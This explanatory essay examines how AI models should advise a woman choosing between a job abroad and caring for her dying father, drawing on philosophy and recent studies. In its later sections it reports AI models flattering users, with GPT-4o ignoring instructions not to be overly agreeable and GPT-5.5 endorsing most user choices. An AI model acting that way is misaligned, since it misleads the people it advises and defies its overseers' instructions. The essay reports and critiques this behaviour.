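Questions like hers are common. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. An assistant that answers "go" or "stay" has ranked two options, but what she has said doesn't determine which should come first. Going is better for her career and staying is better for her family, so neither is better in both respects. A question about mileage could settle a choice between two cars, but there may be no question that would settle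 hers.

### Options and criteria that form during the conversation

A shop has a fixed stock, but the woman has options beyond the two she mentioned. She could ask the employer to hold the post for six months, go for only one year, or share her father's care with her brother. An assistant that compares only going and staying may leave out the best option.

Holding people to a fixed pair of options may also unsettle them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Some talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in a written form. In one exchange about finding a better-paid job, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better. The participant wanted to combine them. The agent agreed that this made sense, then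 asked which one the participant would try first.

In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who wrote alone. The people the agent pressed most often to decide had the most doubts. The pressing may not have caused the doubt, since the agent is also more likely to ask again when people hesitate. Doubt is not always bad, and the agent's users also became more flexible about their careers.

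The woman's criteria are unsettled too. "Career" could mean money, interesting work or keeping up with her friends. "Family" could mean making sure her father gets good care, which she might arrange from Singapore, or keeping him company, which she could not do from there. When the assistant asks what she means, she may report a priority she already had or form one to answer the question.

### A choice that may change what she values

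Someone who buys a laptop usually wants much the same things from it a year later, but the woman's choice may change her priorities. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses others, including watching someone you love slowly die. Staying could therefore change the woman as much as going.

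Three years in Singapore may lead her to care more about her work and be glad she went, while three years of looking after her father may lead her to care more about her family and be glad she stayed. If either choice would change her so that she approves of it, asking which one she would later approve of won't help.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes combining the values a person holds at different times. The figures below are invented and leave out her past.

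| Who is judging | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| The woman today | 50 | 55 |
| The woman in three years, having made that choice | 80 | 75 |

If her present values have weight w and her future values have weight 1 − w, going scores 50w + 80(1 − w) and staying scores 55w + 75(1 − w). The scores are equal when w is one half, staying scores higher when w is larger, and going scores higher when it is smaller. She also can't be sure how she will change, so Pettigrew would weight each possible future by its likelihood.

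Paul objects that this method treats the woman's future self like another person whose interests she has to balance against her own. The method also assumes that an 80 from one self means the same as an 80 from another. Even if Pettigrew can answer both objections, somebody has to choose w, and the woman has probably never thought about what w should be.

According to Bykvist's (2015) review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, Paul's own solution is that such a choice can be rational if a person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out well. This doesn't clearly favour Singapore, because caring for a dying parent would be a discovery too.

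Other philosophers doubt that people know so little beforehand. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. The assistant could similarly ask whether the woman has lived abroad or nursed anyone. It could also tell her how many people are glad they emigrated. But Sarah Moss warns that people can treat such a figure as their own chances only if they can rule out being an exception. The woman may be an exception, since most emigrants don't leave a dying father behind.

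### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose the woman knows all the relevant facts and still can't say which option is better. An extra 1,000 euros a year from the employer probably wouldn't make the choice clear, so the two options are not equally good, just as laptops A and B were not tied. Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared.

Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". The difference between equal options is zero, while options on a par have a real difference that favours neither. Chang's example is a choice between philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, and law, which offers financial security. Both may be about as good for someone overall, in very different ways.

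Parity is a problem for any ranker that gives each option a single score. The Singapore job with the extra 1,000 euros is better than the job without it, but both may be on a par with staying. If the ranker treats parity as a tie, both versions of the job get the same score as staying, and so the same score as each other, even though one is better.

Chang thinks that people whose options are on a par can create new reasons by committing to something. The woman might commit to being there for her father, and his need for company would then give her a stronger reason to stay. The assistant can help her imagine that commitment, but can't make it for her.

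Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. One of Chang's arguments for it, applied to this case, starts with a job abroad so bad that staying is clearly better, and improves the job a little at a time until it matches the real offer. She says no small improvement could turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so the real offer must be comparable with staying. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that if "comparable" is vague, this is like arguing that a single grain of sand is a heap because taking away one grain never stops a pile from being a heap.

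Dorr and colleagues attribute hard comparisons of this kind to vagueness, and would say that one option may be better without being definitely better. Whether the options are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ordered, no adviser is in a position to tell the woman that one is definitely better for her.

### Which values models favour

AI models will choose between the options in a personal dilemma when made to. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. Of these, 3,095 came from the women's forum, 1,760 from the careers forum, 484 from the friendship forum and 389 from the men's forum. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town.

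The researchers asked GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option in one to four words. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92 per cent. The labels contained 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped in stages into four broad ones. They then had three models pick an option in every dilemma without explaining why. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 per cent of the choices unchanged.

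Chen and colleagues measured a model's preferences by calculating how often each value won against each of the other three and averaging the results. They report the differences between these averages. Every contest between two different values has one winner, so the four averages must have a mean of 50 per cent, and the approximate winning rates can be calculated from the differences.

| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
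|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and growth | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement and impact | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security and stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Benevolence and connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

All three models favoured growth over connection, by about 33 points in the friendship forum, 18 to 24 in the careers forum and 7 to 13 in the women's forum. In the men's forum, DeepSeek's preference for growth could have been due to chance. Security won 6 to 9 points more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

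The large gap in the friendship forum doesn't necessarily mean the models undervalue friends. People often ask strangers about a friendship because it is going badly, and leaving may then be good advice. Chen and colleagues compared the models with an even split, not with the answers of wise or experienced people, so the results show a tendency but don't establish that it is a mistake.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices by three models may not represent other models or other ways of asking. They also acknowledge that an option may express several values at once, and that they relied on GPT-4o to identify the main one. Staying with a sick father, for instance, might express love, duty or fear of change. If GPT-4o labelled it "stability", the woman's dilemma would count as a choice between growth and security, and connection would be left out.

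Changing the model can also change the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two OpenAI models recommended pension investments from the same eleven products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o did.

### Whether the advice changes what people do

A model may give different advice in a conversation than when it has to pick an option. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. When asked the question directly, GPT-5.5 gave away the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount to people, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

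The advice had no detectable effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of several pounds. People nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. The AI endorsed what people were doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers, which may be one reason its advice had so little effect.

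Luettgau and colleagues seem to have found a much larger influence. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Of those who discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, about 75 per cent said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. The rate was lower for careers, at 65 per cent, but people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem had no higher well-being than a comparison group who had talked about hobbies.

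In that comparison group, 60 per cent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how many would have done the same without one. Someone whom GPT-4o told to call their father may have been about to call him anyway. The figures are also self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

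Opinions seem easier to change. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a chatbot's advice influenced people's answers to a moral dilemma even when it gave no reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report that models were as persuasive as human advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, although people trusted the humans more. According to a summary of this work in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people were less likely to adopt advice that came with bad reasons. Perhaps people accept unexplained advice but notice a poor argument.

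An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Stanford (2026) describes experiments in which models that took the user's side in personal conflicts left people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right. If the woman complains that her brother never helps, an assistant that simply agrees may make her less willing to ask him for help, and she would lose one of her options.

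None of these experiments followed anyone through a decision as large as emigrating. They suggest that a model can change what the woman thinks about her choice, but how often it would change the choice itself is uncertain.

### Using only what she has said

The assistant has to decide what, if anything, to add to the woman's statement that career and family both matter. If it adds nothing, it can't recommend going or staying, but it can still rule out some options. For example, if another company offered her a worse job even farther from home, the assistant could rule that job out because the Singapore job would be better for both her career and her family.

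Applied strictly, this approach would stop the assistant from mentioning anything the woman hasn't raised. The assistant couldn't point out that other jobs may come along but her father may not live long, or ask how her health would hold up if she nursed him alone, though a friend giving good advice would bring up such things.

In a more sensible version, the assistant can raise new considerations, but the woman decides how much they matter. Its choice of considerations would still influence her. If it asked four questions about her prospects and one about her father, the job could seem more important, just as extra columns about the screen made the screen seem more important in a table of laptops.

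An assistant that tries to follow the user can also end up agreeing with whatever the user seems to want. If the woman says she is leaning towards going, that is some evidence of her preferences, but she may be leaning that way because she is exhausted after a week of hospital visits. The assistant needs to check whether going fits what she says matters to her.

### Adding a view of what is good for her, and disclosing it

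The assistant could instead tell her that it would stay because, in its view, time with a dying parent matters more than a promotion. She would then know the value judgement behind the advice and could reject it. Cancer patients whose doctors used Watson for Oncology could not do the same if nobody told them that its ranking put survival first.

Disclosure may not weaken the influence much, because people follow moral advice even without reasons. A model's advice also reaches far more people than a friend's. If the woman's aunt believes that children should always stay near their parents, she influences one family, and other relatives may disagree with her. A popular assistant that gave advice based on the same belief would reach millions of people. Chen and colleagues call this risk value homogenization. The influence may also change with use. Akbulut and colleagues found that, over five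 days of relationship advice, repeated conversations had more effect than personalisation on how competent and close the AI seemed to people.

An assistant also can't disclose the values behind its advice if it hasn't identified them. GPT-5.5's direct answers about the £97 suggested that it would always put charity first, but in conversation it recommended keeping most of the money. A disclosure based on those direct answers would have misled the people the model advised.

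The assistant still has good reason to give a view when the woman asks for one. She may want something to argue with, and she may learn more from her reaction to "I would stay" than from another question. But if the options are on a par, the assistant should present its answer as one reasonable way to choose, because there is no correct answer to report.

### Adding only what nearly everyone wants

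A compromise is to add a few default goods that most people want whatever else they value, such as health, income and future options. These resemble the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, which include basic liberties, opportunities and income.

In a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls divided responsibility between society and its members. Society is responsible for giving everyone equal liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of resources, while individuals are responsible for their own ends and for adjusting them to the share they can expect. On this view, someone who develops a taste for expensive wine can't demand a larger income to pay for it.

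Under this division, the assistant would supply means and leave ends to the woman. It could explain her right to carer's leave, what home nursing costs and what to ask her father's doctors, which would help her whatever she chose. But supplying means is different from recommending the option that brings the most of them. Rawls used primary goods to compare citizens' claims on society, not to tell individuals how to live, so his argument gives little support to an assistant that ranks her options by income.

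The defaults also give no clear answer in her case. Income favours Singapore. Health may favour it too if nursing her father would wear her out, though worrying about him from abroad might be worse. Keeping her options open favours staying if she will get other offers, and going if this is her last chance to change careers. The assistant would still need to decide how much weight to give each of the three.

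Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help people who pursue individual plans more than people whose idea of a good life depends on close ties and shared duties. The objection applies even more strongly to advice. Someone who believes that a daughter belongs at her father's bedside may not see open options as a benefit, because the point of a commitment is to close some of them. Favouring open options by default also resembles the preference for exploration that Chen and colleagues found in models.

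Rawls accepted that no set of institutions can be neutral in its effects on different ways of life. That is a reasonable defence for a government, which must have some tax system. An assistant needs this defence less, because it can ask a user whether she wants to keep her options open. Thin defaults, such as the assumption that health and money matter, are most useful for deciding what to check. An assistant that asks every user in a similar position about both will catch serious oversights without assuming how much either should count.

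### What the companies ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the public Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of the early 2025 version, models should help users "make their own best decisions". They should not steer users with an agenda, but should try to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate.

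In the woman's case, these instructions would let a model tell her that flying home every month is unrealistic on the salary she has been offered, but not push her towards staying on the grounds that children owe their parents care. Cases between these are harder. "You may regret missing his last months" is critical feedback if she has said she wants to be close to him, but closer to steering if she hasn't.

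Anthropic replaced the guiding document for its model Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the new "constitution" is meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude can therefore have a view of what is good for a user, but the user makes the decision.

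Written instructions of this kind are weak evidence of how a model behaves. In the career trial, GPT-4o's instructions for the second group were not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but Nepal and colleagues found that it praised or reassured people in 52 per cent of its turns and challenged them in about 1 per cent. It was much better at following rules that are easy to check, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, which it met 72 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but the much newer GPT-5.5 also endorsed most of what people told it in the donation experiment, where its instructions didn't warn against this.

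### A list, a conditional ranking or a recommendation

The assistant could give the woman an unordered list of reasons for going and for staying. This puts the least pressure on her and may remind her of something she has overlooked. But one reason still has to come first, and she may count the reasons on each side as though a better flat mattered as much as her father's last year.

A conditional ranking gives an order for each set of priorities, such as "if closeness matters most, stay, and if your career matters most, go". It shows the user what the decision depends on without deciding how much each priority should matter. The conditions still have to be right, though, and the ones in this example are probably wrong.

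Suppose J is the value to her of the job and F is the value of being near her father. If she stays, she has a chance p of a similar job later. If she goes, visits home preserve a share q of what she would have had with him. Assuming that the values can be added and that a later job would be just as good, the options are worth:

going = J + qF

staying = F + pJ

Staying is better when (1 − q)F is greater than (1 − p)J. If p is 50 per cent and q is 25 per cent, that is true whenever F is more than two-thirds of J. Someone who values the job at 100 and being near her father at 80 should therefore stay, even though the simple conditional ranking would have put Singapore first.

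She is unlikely to know F or J as numbers, and if the options are on a par, those numbers may not exist. But the assistant can use the formula to work out what to ask. She can more easily find out whether the employer would wait and how often she could fly home than decide whether career or family matters more. The assistant can put the condition in ordinary words: "If you would regret missing this year with your father more than you would regret a one-in-two chance of never getting such a job again, staying is the better choice."

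Sometimes the facts justify a frank recommendation. If the employer will hold the job for a year and her father's doctors expect him to live for a few months, p is close to 1, and staying for now is better for almost any weights she gives the two losses. An assistant that gave her only a balanced list would withhold useful advice. A recommendation is much harder to justify if the offer expires on Friday and her father may live for ten years, because the answer depends on those weights.

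In that case she may go through every condition and still find that neither loss seems worse. The assistant can tell her that both choices are reasonable and offer to help her plan either one. Nepal and colleagues advise designers to limit how often an agent demands a decision, and to have it accept when someone declines to make one.
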